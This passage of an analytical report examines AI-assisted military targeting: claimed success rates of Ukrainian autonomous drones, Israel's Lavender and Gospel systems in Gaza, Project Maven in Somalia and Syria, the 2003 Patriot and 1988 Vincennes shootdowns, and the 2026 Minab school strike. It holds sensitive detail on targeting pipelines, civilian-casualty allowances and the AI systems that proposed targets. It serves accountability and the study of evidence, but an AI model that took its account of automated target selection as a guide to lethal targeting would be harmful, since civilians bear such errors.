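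RSIS's *Intermediate-Range Strike Drones* (2026) goes further and calls such drones immune to jamming. That holds only once the drone has its target, because the operator needs a link to choose one. An officer of Ukraine's Azov corps said in The War Zone's *Inside Ukraine's AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines* that his unit uses Starlink satellites and other systems for this link. He said the drones can also recognise and attack a target with no operator, but his unit's policy forbids it. If Russia learned to cut those links, Ukraine would carry out fewer strikes under this policy, and commanders would have a reason to drop it.

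The published success rates are much less well supported than the principle. CSIS reports, based on interviews, that onboard guidance raised success from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. It calls this a three- to fourfold improvement, although the two ranges imply anything from 3.5 to eight times. It also puts skilled pilots at 30% to 50% without guidance. The 80% figure predates most of the drones. In 2024 a Ukrainian official quoted by The Christian Science Monitor predicted hit rates of about that level once AI took over. Litnarovych's *Ukrainian AI Drone Maker Reveals Game-Changing TFL-1 Autonomous Drone* reports that The Fourth Law claims two to five times as many successful missions. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* reports that a Russian Telegram channel studying captured technology puts the Hornet's success rate above 80%.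 None of these figures comes with an independent count of launches and hits.

Outside analysts can count some of the hits, but they can't calculate a success rate because nobody outside the armed forces knows how many drones were launched. RSIS cites 130 strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May 2026 that analysts had assessed, and the blog Events in Ukraine reports that a French researcher has mapped more than 1,000 mid-range strikes since the start of the year. These counts are good evidence that the drones hit things often. However, the 130 strikes could have come from 160 launches, a success rate of 81%, or from 650 launches, a rate of 20%. Okunev's report that one unit now achieves in a day what used to take it a week has the same limitation. The unit's deputy commander credits better tactics, experience and intelligence as well as the drone, which is also available in far larger numbers.

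The success rate also depends on which drones are counted. If 100 drones take off, 40 are stopped by shotguns, nets and interceptors, and 48 of the other 60 hit, the success rate is 48% of drones launched but 80% of those that get to attack. The Azov officer estimates that electronic warfare makes up only about a tenth of the effort against drones, so a drone that defeats every jammer still faces the other defences. Matviyuk's estimate can likewise be consistent with a high hit rate. Software that finds 45% of the targets and hits 80% of those it finds will hit 36% of all the targets present.

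Everyone who supplies these numbers has something to gain. Manufacturers want orders, and crews want more drones and public support. The Russians may play down their losses to protect morale or exaggerate the threat to get better defences. The Omega unit's deputy commander told Okunev that both sides inflate their successes. Admissions against the speaker's interest, such as a drone maker calling the technology raw, deserve more weight, but even those can go out of date within months. The drone maker's remark dates from May 2025, before the Hornet campaign, while Matviyuk's estimate appeared in March 2026, when Ukrainian units were already flying Hornets in combat.

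There is almost no record of misidentification. Videos of hits are published far more often than videos of misses, and a drone that destroys a good decoy can look successful from the air. The success rates also count a strike on the vehicle the drone locked onto as a success, regardless of who was inside. The deputy commander measures effectiveness by "the burnt metal on the ground", which is a fair test of whether a drone hit something. But when a van burns on a road shared with civilians, it may no longer be possible to tell whose it was.

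## Records of AI-assisted strike campaigns in Gaza and Somalia

Records of whole campaigns show more about who was killed than counts of vehicles hit by drones do, because they cover the dead as well as the targets. The two best-known records of campaigns that used AI are both incomplete. Intelligence officers have described how the Israeli army chose its targets in Gaza, but outsiders can't match their accounts to particular strikes. In Somalia, outsiders have counted strikes and deaths, but they don't know which strikes involved AI.

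### Scoring people by resemblance

An analyst can usually check a recognition model's label by looking at the same picture, but can't tell from a picture whether someone belongs to an armed group. Software for identifying members therefore has to use indirect signs, such as whom a person phones, and score each person by how closely these resemble the signs for known members.

Human Rights Watch (2024) studied a talk by a senior Israeli intelligence officer and concluded that Israel's software does this through positive-unlabelled learning. In ordinary training, every example has a label. Here the developers have only a list of known fighters and a much larger population whose status they don't know. If $y=1$ means that a person is a fighter and $s=1$ means that the person is on the list, then for someone with characteristics $x$,

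$$P(s=1\mid x)=P(s=1\mid y=1,x)\;P(y=1\mid x).$$

Developers can estimate the left-hand side, the chance that such a person is on the list, from the training data. The army wants the last term, the chance that the person is a fighter. To calculate it, developers must make an assumption about the middle term, the share of such fighters that intelligence has already found. The simplest assumption is that this share is the same for every kind of fighter, as if the list were a random sample of fighters. That was probably untrue in Gaza. Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, quotes an officer who said the army had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war, and these were the people it now wanted to find.

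The method also makes errors hard to detect. Someone who isn't on the list but gets a high score may be an undiscovered fighter or a civilian who leads a similar life, and the training data look the same in both cases. A reviewer who checks the phone records that produced the score will find the same resemblance to a fighter. Even the strike may not settle the question, because analysts can't tell from a body whether the man was a fighter, though they can often recognise a wrecked launcher.

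War can also change what a person's behavior indicates. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, describes a "target machine" and lists signs that could raise a person's score as a suspected militant, such as frequent changes of phone or address. In October 2023 Israel ordered more than a million people in northern Gaza to leave their homes, so a new address became very weak evidence that someone was a militant. The book doesn't name Lavender, and it isn't publicly known whether Lavender used these signs.

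### What officers said about Lavender and the Gospel

Abraham's account is based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to choose targets in the war that followed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. They spoke anonymously to +972, an Israeli-Palestinian magazine, and its Hebrew partner, Local Call. +972 shared the accounts with the Guardian (Fortune, 2024), so the Guardian's report is not independent confirmation.

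According to the officers, Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, and people above a threshold became potential targets. Four officers said it had marked about 37,000 people, most of them suspected junior fighters. Another program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted the army when a marked person came home, and aircraft then bombed the house, usually at night with the family inside.

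The Gospel marks buildings instead of people. Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist who co-wrote a 2026 paper on Lavender, says in the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026) that the Gospel classifies buildings by their use, but that much less is known about it than about Lavender. Human Rights Watch thinks it probably learns in the same way as Lavender. Its reported targets include tunnels, the homes of suspected militants, and "power targets", which are civilian buildings that the army attacks to shock civilians into pressuring Hamas. If that description is right, striking a power target is not a misidentification, because the software found the kind of building the army wanted. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports that the military openly credits the Gospel with finding targets quickly while reducing civilian casualties.

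The officers also said that, about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff measured Lavender's error rate by manually checking a random sample of several hundred people it had selected. The staff judged about 90% of the selections correct. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind them. One senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, checking only that the target was a man, since Hamas's military wing has no women.

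That check might reveal that a suspect's wife was using his phone, but not that his brother or son was. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes came from phones that had passed to someone else. The officers said it also wrongly flagged people who shared a militant's name and nickname, and police, civil defence workers and relatives whose communications resembled those of fighters.

One person spending 20 seconds on each of the 37,000 names would need 206 hours to review them all. A hundred analysts working ten-hour days could spend an hour on each name and finish in 37 days. A fuller review was therefore possible, but it would have slowed the bombing, and B. said commanders were shouting for more targets.

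Israel's military, the IDF, rejects this account. It told the Guardian that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives" or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources". It also said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and assess expected civilian harm case by case.

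The first part of the denial is hard to reconcile with statements by the military's own officers. In his 2023 talk, the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described software that ranks people by their likeness to known militants, and said it had identified Hamas missile squad commanders in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes this was Lavender or a closely related system. The talk doesn't show how the army used the software after October 2023, and he stressed that people made the decisions. The dispute over human review is harder to resolve because the IDF cites what its directives require, while the officers describe what they did. Both accounts could be accurate if officers ignored the directives. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) compares the two accounts and finds that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale.

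The officers' accounts are somewhat credible because several of them admitted to conduct that could get them into trouble, but the accounts conflict in places. One officer said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, while others said the army approved the general use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war and expanded them later. It is therefore unclear how many of the 37,000 the army attacked.

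### What the 90% figure leaves out

The staff sampled people whom Lavender had already selected, so the 90% is its precision. At that rate, about 3,700 of the 37,000 names would be wrong. If the sample was 300 people, the margin of sampling error alone would be about 3.4 percentage points either way, which gives a range of roughly 2,400 to 5,000 wrong names.

The army also changed the threshold, which is a bigger problem. B. said that on days without enough targets it attacked people with lower scores, and that the list peaked at 37,000 names. Suppose the sample came from a list of 20,000 names, and a lower threshold then added 17,000 more, of whom 60% were fighters. Precision over the whole list would fall to 76%, with 8,800 wrong names instead of the 3,700 implied by the 90% test result, which officers could still truthfully cite.

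The result also depends on what the checkers counted as correct. The officers said the sample measured "affiliation with Hamas", which ran Gaza's government as well as a military wing. One person who had worked with Lavender's developers said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. If the checkers used the same loose definition, they would have counted a police officer as a correct identification. If they relied on the same intercepted communications as the software, they would have repeated some of its errors.

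There is also a statistical reason to doubt the figure of 3,700 wrong names. About 2.3 million people lived in Gaza, so it would mean that Lavender wrongly flagged only about one civilian in 600. That rate is less impressive given that half the population is female and many are children, but it would still be very good for software working from such indirect signs. Either Lavender was remarkably selective, or the people checking its output counted doubtful names as correct.

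### More mistakes or more strikes

Most of the civilians killed in these strikes may have died in attacks on correctly identified militants. Two officers said that in the first weeks the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. Another officer gave the example of one militant at home with ten civilians. If the army bombed 100 such houses and Lavender was right about 90 of the men, it would kill 90 militants, ten misidentified men and 1,000 other people. Perfect identification would have spared ten houses and 110 of the 1,010 civilians. The other 900 would still have died because of the army's rule on acceptable losses.

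Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues on similar grounds that the main danger of AI was scale. According to one published account, the chief of staff told Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu two days into the war that the air force had hit 1,500 targets and did not have the 5,000 approved targets Netanyahu wanted. By day 35 the army said it had struck 15,000, more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014, which makes the daily rate at least about three times as high. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* likewise judges that the army used AI more for speed than for accuracy.

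It is unclear how much of this increase AI caused, because the government was also demanding more bombing and the army had just made every member of Hamas's military wing a target, whatever his rank. NZ Herald reports that some people familiar with Israeli practice think automation enabled the army to accept more civilian deaths, which would make the looser rules partly an effect of AI. Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* argues more cautiously that AI amplified existing failures rather than causing the death toll. This reading seems safer, since an army willing to bomb with little regard for civilians can do so without AI, though it would have taken much longer to find tens of thousands of named people.

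Most of the newer evidence is testimony. In *‘NAZA’* (2026), Abraham and Szor describe their documentary, which draws on interviews with 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. The title is the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. The directors say that in many cases the intended target was not in the house, an error that better Lavender scores would not fix. They had already published some of the testimony in earlier articles, so the film is not a fully independent check on those articles. Israeli leaders have called the film an invented story, according to Internazionale's *Perché Naza spaventa Israele* (2026). The official position is still that Israel made great efforts to avoid civilian deaths, according to Jutarnji list's *Procurila šokantna svjedočanstva izraelskih obavještajaca o tajnim sustavima za likvidacije* (2026).

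Ben Daniel notes that in January 2026 Israeli military officials reportedly accepted an overall death toll of around 70,000, after disputing the Gaza Health Ministry's counts during the fighting. That total includes people killed in every kind of attack, so it can't show how accurate Lavender was, and nobody has published a second measurement of its accuracy.

### Somalia before and after Maven

US forces began using Maven's recognition models in Somalia in December 2017, at Baledogle, an air base where special forces were stationed. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) compares the two years before that date with the two years after. The Intercept published this analysis jointly with Airwars, a British group that has compiled reports of US strikes in Somalia since 2007. The last row below is based on the figures summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Project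 Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026).

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the rise in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 came from the higher toll per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but the earlier share of one in seven represents only about nine of 64 strikes. If the true risk had stayed the same, a gap this large would occur by chance roughly a quarter of the time.

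In 2017, shortly before Maven arrived, President Donald Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", and his administration loosened a rule that had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more. Shabibi acknowledges these factors and says it is nearly impossible to establish AI's role because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it.

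The timing suggests that the new rules mattered more than Maven at first. Amnesty International counted 34 strikes in the last nine months of 2017, after the designation, and 47 in all of 2018. That is just under four a month in both periods, so the pace hardly changed in Maven's first year. It then jumped to 24 strikes in the first two months of 2019, and better software may have contributed to that rise. Special operations troops in Somalia also disconnected the early software for a time because they found it useless, so some of the strikes after Maven's arrival probably didn't involve it.

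Better recording could also account for part of the rise. US Africa Command, which runs the campaign, denied causing any civilian deaths in Somalia until April 2019, when an internal review led it to acknowledge two from a strike a year earlier, as PRI (2019) reported. Amnesty had just published its own investigation. Airwars draws on local and US media, military statements, other investigators and Somali social media, according to *Back Again* (2023), so its count grows when any of these sources covers strikes more thoroughly. If, for example, the sources had recorded half of the civilian deaths before December 2017 and two-thirds afterwards, the true toll would have been about 0.78 deaths per strike in both periods, and the apparent rise would come entirely from better reporting.

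A single incident could noticeably change totals this small. Defense One's *The Hidden Damage of Trump’s Secret War in Somalia* (2019) describes a strike on the village of Illimey that witnesses said killed five civilians in early December 2017, the month Maven arrived. Africa Command released no record of a strike on that date. Five deaths would be a fifth of the "before" total.

The headline comparison therefore can't show that Maven caused civilian deaths. Shabibi's narrower conclusion, that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, is sound. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but the quoted reply contains no data. AI may also have increased the number of strikes without making any single strike worse, since one of Maven's aims was to find more targets faster. In that case, an analysis that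 adjusted for the number of strikes would remove the effect it was meant to measure.

### The Barisha strike

The attack on a vehicle during the October 2019 raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha, Syria, has a better-documented link to AI. Maven's software detected the vehicle about 300 metres from al-Baghdadi's compound. Most US surveillance was pointed at the compound, which helps explain why the people watching missed the vehicle. The attack killed Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. The survivor, Barakat, a 35-year-old father of five, lost his right arm.

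Barakat told NPR, the US public broadcaster, that the three had finished a day's work at an olive press and his friends were driving him home. The US military rejected his claim, then opened a second review in response to an NPR investigation but never released the results. Maven's part in the attack became public only in 2026, through Katrina Manson's book.

This detection would count as a success in an accuracy test even if Barakat's account is true. Without it, the three men might have driven past unnoticed. If the passengers had been gunmen on their way to the compound, the same detection might have saved American lives. When a system finds more objects, commanders must therefore decide who is inside more of them, often with little time, and better detection doesn't help them decide.

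### Data for a fair comparison

A fair comparison would need a record, for every strike, of whether AI detected, scored or ranked the target or proposed the weapon. US forces apparently lacked such a record for their February 2024 strikes in Iraq and Syria. The military later judged it "more likely than not" that one of the strikes had killed two civilians, according to Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*, but Central Command could not say whether AI had helped choose that target. The Pentagon already reviews allegations of civilian harm for Congress, and Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) describes one such report, on attacks in Yemen in 2025. Recording in these reviews whether AI was used would be a small change.

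Analysts would also need to know the rules in force, the rank of the approving officer, the type of target, the weapon, the number of people nearby and the time spent on review. They could then compare strikes made with and without AI in similar circumstances. They would need records of rejected targets too, because strike records leave out errors that reviewers caught.

Commanders may still use AI for different kinds of strikes, such as hurried ones. A staggered introduction would help with this. Suppose that base A gets the software six months before base B, under the same rules. If $h$ is the share of strikes that harm civilians, the estimated effect over those six months is

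$$(h_{A,\text{after}}-h_{A,\text{before}})-(h_{B,\text{after}}-h_{B,\text{before}}).$$

If the share rises from 14% to 20% at base A and from 14% to 18% at base B, the software accounts for two points of the six-point rise at base A, as long as the bases would otherwise have changed in the same way. Even a simple comparison needs about 600 strikes with AI and 600 without to distinguish reliably between harm rates of 14% and 20%. Shabibi's analysis had only 217 strikes, so the Pentagon would have to pool data from several campaigns.

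The comparison should cover total harm as well as harm per strike. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, which works to reduce civilian casualties, thinks AI might help militaries improve their record, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* She may be right about individual strikes, but if AI halved civilian deaths per strike and tripled the number of strikes, total civilian deaths would rise by half.

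To assess Lavender's accuracy, investigators would need each person's score, which only Israel has, and the threshold on the day of the strike. They would also need evidence of whether each person in a random sample belonged to an armed group, provided by people who had not seen the scores. The sample would have to include people below the threshold.

DeCamp (2026) reports in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* that Africa Command still announces its strikes in Somalia but in 2025 stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm.

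## Investigations of mistaken attacks, from the Patriot shootdowns to Minab

Investigations can sometimes explain why a particular attack went wrong, which campaign totals can't. Investigators may see what the equipment recorded, question the people who used it and work out which step failed. Two of the best-documented cases, from 1988 and 2003, involved automated air-defence systems that followed hand-written rules and did not use machine learning. Their crews, like today's reviewers, had to decide how far to trust what a screen showed when they had little time to check it. The deadliest recent case, the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, has no published findings, so much of the public account comes from officials who spoke anonymously.

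### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Early on 23 March 2003, a US Army Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Royal Air Force held a board of inquiry, and the British Ministry of Defence published a summary of the board's findings in 2004.

Patriot tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and launches interceptors at them. Its computer classified each object partly by its flight profile and partly by whether it answered an electronic identification signal, known as IFF for "identification friend or foe". According to the board, the error developed like this:

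1. As the Tornado descended towards its base, its flight profile met the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars.
2. The battery sent an IFF signal and got no answer. The board thought the Tornado's IFF equipment had probably failed without the crew knowing.
3. The battery's screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at it.
4. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in what they believed was self-defence.

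The board blamed several factors. The computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, and the board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known Iraqi threat. The rules of engagement did too little to protect a friendly aircraft that the computer had misclassified. The Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice in spotting false alarms. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had no wider picture of the airspace. The board found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

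Broad criteria catch more missiles but also flag more friendly aircraft. If IFF had failed on 1% of the war's first 41,000 sorties, 410 friendly flights would have given no reply, so a missing reply was weak evidence that an aircraft was hostile. The Pentagon's Defense Science Board, which reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005, also found that crews had learned to trust largely automatic software. It accepted that a heavy missile attack would require such a design, but the crews in Iraq did not face attacks of that kind.

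On 2 April 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes in *Army of None* (2018) how a false ballistic missile track appeared on the screens and an officer ordered the launchers from standby to ready. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. The crew that shot down the Tornado had accepted a wrong classification, but this officer had not meant to approve an attack.

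### The Vincennes, where the data were largely right

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system had tracked the airliner mostly correctly. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the Navy's investigation, which compared the system's recordings with what the crew said to one another in the seven minutes between the airliner's take-off and the missile launch.

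| | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| Height | Climbing | Descending towards the ship |
| Speed | Steady climbing speed, about 380 knots | Accelerating |
| IFF code | Civilian | Military, of a kind linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |

The military code probably came from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, an airport that served both civilian and military aircraft. An operator had left the IFF equipment checking the area around the airport instead of moving it to follow the airliner. After someone called out "F-14", others interpreted later information to match. In his report, Fogarty called this "scenario fulfillment" and thought that stress and unconscious distortion of data might have played a major role.

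The ship was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats at the time. The crew looked for the flight in an airline timetable, but it had taken off 27 minutes late. The large displays did not directly show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare successive height readings. Fogarty recommended changing the displays to fix this. O'Connor (2026) recalls in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that later investigations, including one by Newsweek, blamed the error on overwhelmed people.

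The crew of the Vincennes would probably not have shot down the airliner if they had trusted their system more, whereas the Patriot crew might have spared the Tornado if they had trusted theirs less. A general instruction to trust or doubt the machine would therefore have helped in only one of the two cases, and neither crew could tell whether its system was right. An independent source of information could have helped both crews. The captain of the frigate USS Sides, which was tracking the same airliner, had judged it no threat, and a link to the wider air picture might have shown the Patriot crew that the Tornado was friendly.

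### What is known about the strike on the Minab school

On the morning of Saturday 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, a missile wrecked the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, near the Strait of Hormuz. Saturday is a school day in Iran. According to *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, an Associated Press (AP) article in The Philadelphia Inquirer, teachers had heard that bombs were falling on Tehran and were phoning parents to ask them to collect their children. Some parents had already arrived when the school was hit.

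Published death tolls run from 156 to 182. O'Connor gives 156, including 120 children. Airwars spent months identifying victims from public information and has named 157 (123 children and 34 adults). It puts the total between 157 and 168. Its count is the best supported because it rests on names. In March, Iranian state media reported at least 175 deaths, according to a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The highest figure, 182 (168 children and 14 adults), also comes from Iranian state media and is cited by Cohen in the CNN report *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. State media had earlier given 168 as the total, so some later reports may have mistaken that total for the number of children.

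The US government has not formally accepted responsibility for the strike. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, came closest when he testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which relays reporting by Bloomberg. President Donald Trump first blamed Iran and said in the summer, "I don't think it was us." He later told Fox News that old intelligence or a mistake by US forces might have led to the strike.

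The evidence of US responsibility is strong. WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike*, an AP report from March, describes footage of a missile hitting the neighbouring military compound while smoke was already rising from the area of the school. Experts identified the missile as a Tomahawk, which no other party to the war is known to have. Cohen's sources say that within a week the first two stages of the military's damage assessment had pointed to the United States. Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) reports that in September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that US forces had struck the school and a sports facility, and that these strikes were war crimes.

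The mission also concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact. The weapon therefore worked, and the attackers were mistaken about the building.

### How a school stayed on the target list

The building had once been part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Satellite images from 2013 show it inside the same compound, and images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The AP dates the dividing wall to about 2017. It also found that a watchtower was gone and that the school's walls had been painted with blue and pink murals bright enough to see from space. Online maps labelled the school, and it had its own website.

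Accounts of what happened inside the US military come mainly from unnamed officials. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that an intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the official database used to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. A US official gave the AP a similar account, which supports this one, although the two outlets may have spoken to the same people.

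The official database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in updates. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. Outdated records were already a problem in the mid-2010s, when some target data in Syria were 10 or 20 years old. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which runs both databases, did not respond directly to questions about these flaws.

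Officials disagree about how the military had recorded the building. The preliminary inquiry found that Central Command had used outdated coordinates from the DIA for a site it took to be part of the base. One of the Washington Post's sources said the military had listed the building as a factory, and another mentioned an arms depot in the same area. These descriptions appeared within two weeks of the strike, and later reports mostly describe a naval facility. Any of these descriptions would have made the building look like a lawful target.

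The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old, but its age can't be the whole explanation. A picture from 2019 would already have shown the wall and probably the murals, and the analyst who spotted the school that year must have had pictures of about the same age. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) explains how a reviewer could have missed the change. Without an older picture for comparison, a new wall gives little reason to doubt a record that describes the whole area as military. The military therefore needed both newer pictures and somebody to ask whether the building's use had changed.

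The military apparently reviewed the building several times without correcting the record. Senator Kaine's office complained in a letter to the defense secretary that the military kept revalidating the school as a target after the 2019 concern. As with extra sensors, extra reviews help only if their errors are independent. If every reviewer relied on the same old record, repeating the review would add almost nothing.

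It isn't publicly known whether anyone asked intelligence agencies to vet this site, which is an optional check. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting in the first strikes of a new campaign would be unthinkable. If commanders requested it, the agencies also failed to identify the school.

### Warnings, staff cuts and the rush to strike

The most serious allegation against senior commanders, reported by Cohen, is that they went ahead despite warnings in databases that the intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", because they were rushing to provide targets at the start of the war. The allegation rests on three anonymous sources, and Central Command did not reply when The New Arab asked about it. If it is true, the school became a target partly because commanders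 ignored a correct warning.

The warnings were probably less specific than a note reading "this is now a school". When date stamps mark hundreds of records as old, a commander knows to recheck them all but not which ones are wrong. Analysts couldn't update everything before the first strikes. Bloomberg's Ben Bartenstein and Krishna Karra reported in *Inside the U.S. 'Kill Chain' That Destroyed an Iranian School* (September 2026) that Trump had asked for an overwhelming air assault in the last days of February, which left less time to compile targets. Officials described the result to them as a "cascade of preventable failures".

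More staff might have made rechecking possible. If each of the first day's 1,000 targets had needed an hour of fresh study, 63 analysts could have done the work in two eight-hour shifts each. The full list of potential targets was longer, and many sites would have needed more than an hour. But unlike a Patriot crew with a minute to decide, U.S. commanders could have allowed time for the work, because the United States chose when to start this war.

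Cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm made such checks harder. In 2022, Congress directed the Pentagon to create a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's sharp cuts to the center stopped its work on updating the no-strike lists, according to Wes Bryant, who led its assessments of civilian harm. Unlike most sources on Minab, Bryant speaks under his own name. An unnamed former Pentagon official told the AP that the strike was a natural result of the cuts and of Hegseth's emphasis on lethality.

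The cuts can't be the only cause. Bryant also says it was well known, while he worked there, that the no-strike list was out of date, and by then the analyst's note had been in the wrong tool for years. The centre might have found the school if it had kept its staff, but nobody has shown that Minab was on its list of places to check. The Decoder quotes a longer-running explanation from Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven. He said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do the work. He also said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

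The speed of the campaign may also have raised the death toll. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, ten times what had been possible before it, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. Iranian state media announced at 10:15 that morning that schools across the country were closing. A slower campaign might have saved most of the children even with the database uncorrected, because the building would probably have been nearly empty a day later.

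Any one of several steps might have prevented these deaths: a link between the analyst's tool and the target database, a current no-strike list, an internet search, or a commander acting on the warnings. Singling out one failure as the cause of the strike is therefore misleading. A US official told CNN that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps.

### What part AI played

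No published evidence suggests that a recognition model labelled an image of the school as a military building, so in that narrow sense AI probably didn't misidentify it. Albergotti's sources, former military officers and people familiar with parts of the campaign, blamed the people who build target lists. They said the compound had probably been on a list the United States had compiled over decades, and that the military mostly uses AI for unknown or moving targets. Albergotti adds that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school.

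That last point shows what a suitable tool could have found if somebody had run it, but it isn't evidence about Maven as it was in February. According to Albergotti, reviewers would have sent the site for closer computer analysis only if they had already noticed something odd. The article also appeared in March, almost four months before CNN reported the ignored warnings and six months before Bloomberg's investigation.

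A second possibility is that Maven turned the stale record into a proposed strike. Defense One (2026) explains that Maven generates potential targets by cross-referencing open and classified sources, such as the DIA's databases. If a record in those sources is false, Maven can cross-reference it correctly and still produce a false target. The Decoder states that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti describes a smaller role, in which Claude scans and summarises documents. Neither account establishes whether Maven or Claude proposed, ranked or summarised this particular site.

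The third possibility is that people relied on the software to catch errors. Officials told several news organisations that over-reliance on AI contributed to the strike, and some staff reportedly expected Maven to flag bad data. This would be an unusual form of automation bias, because they would have been trusting the absence of an alarm instead of a recommendation. The absence of an alarm is reassuring only if the software checks for the problem. If a tool flagged 90% of converted buildings, the lack of a flag would be good evidence that a building hadn't been converted. But the user would see the same screen if the tool didn't check for conversions at all.

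This allegation and the report of ignored warnings could both be true. Senior commanders may have dismissed a general warning about old data while lower-ranking staff assumed that the software would catch any individual record that was wrong. Only the military's records and interviews could confirm this account.

The companies have said little to establish whether AI contributed to the strike. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). That may be true if "at fault" means malfunctioning, but Maven could pass on a false record while working as designed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, The Next Web reported that month. In March, Central Command declined to comment on AI's role.

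An article in Lawfare blames a deeply flawed process for selecting targets and argues that the presence of AI is beside the point. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths in US operations often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI that merely copies current military tasks can speed up such errors. Woodcock and Dorsey make a similar argument about Minab. Lewis's explanation fits the evidence best, because people created and kept the false record, and Maven helped the military act on far more records per day than it could recheck. How much Maven contributed to the Minab strike remains unknown.

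### Two cautions about early blame

Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three US F-15E fighters early in the war. The first accounts blamed air defences, which made the incident look like a repeat of the Patriot shootdowns. Later reports said that a pilot had shot down the fighters. If those reports are right, the incident was not an automation failure, and explaining it requires knowing what the pilot saw, what his instruments showed and what his controllers told him.

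An unproven claim also circulated that AI had selected Tehran's "Police Park" as a target because of its name. Software that searches text could confuse a park's name with its function, much as a sign with a police force's name misled the vision-language models in laboratory tests. But a hurried person reading a list of place names could make the same mistake, and attackers might have had some other reason to strike there. To establish that AI was responsible, investigators would need the system's logs, the record it used and evidence of what reviewers saw before they approved the target. The same kinds of evidence would resolve most of the dispute over Minab.

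### Changes to Maven since the strike

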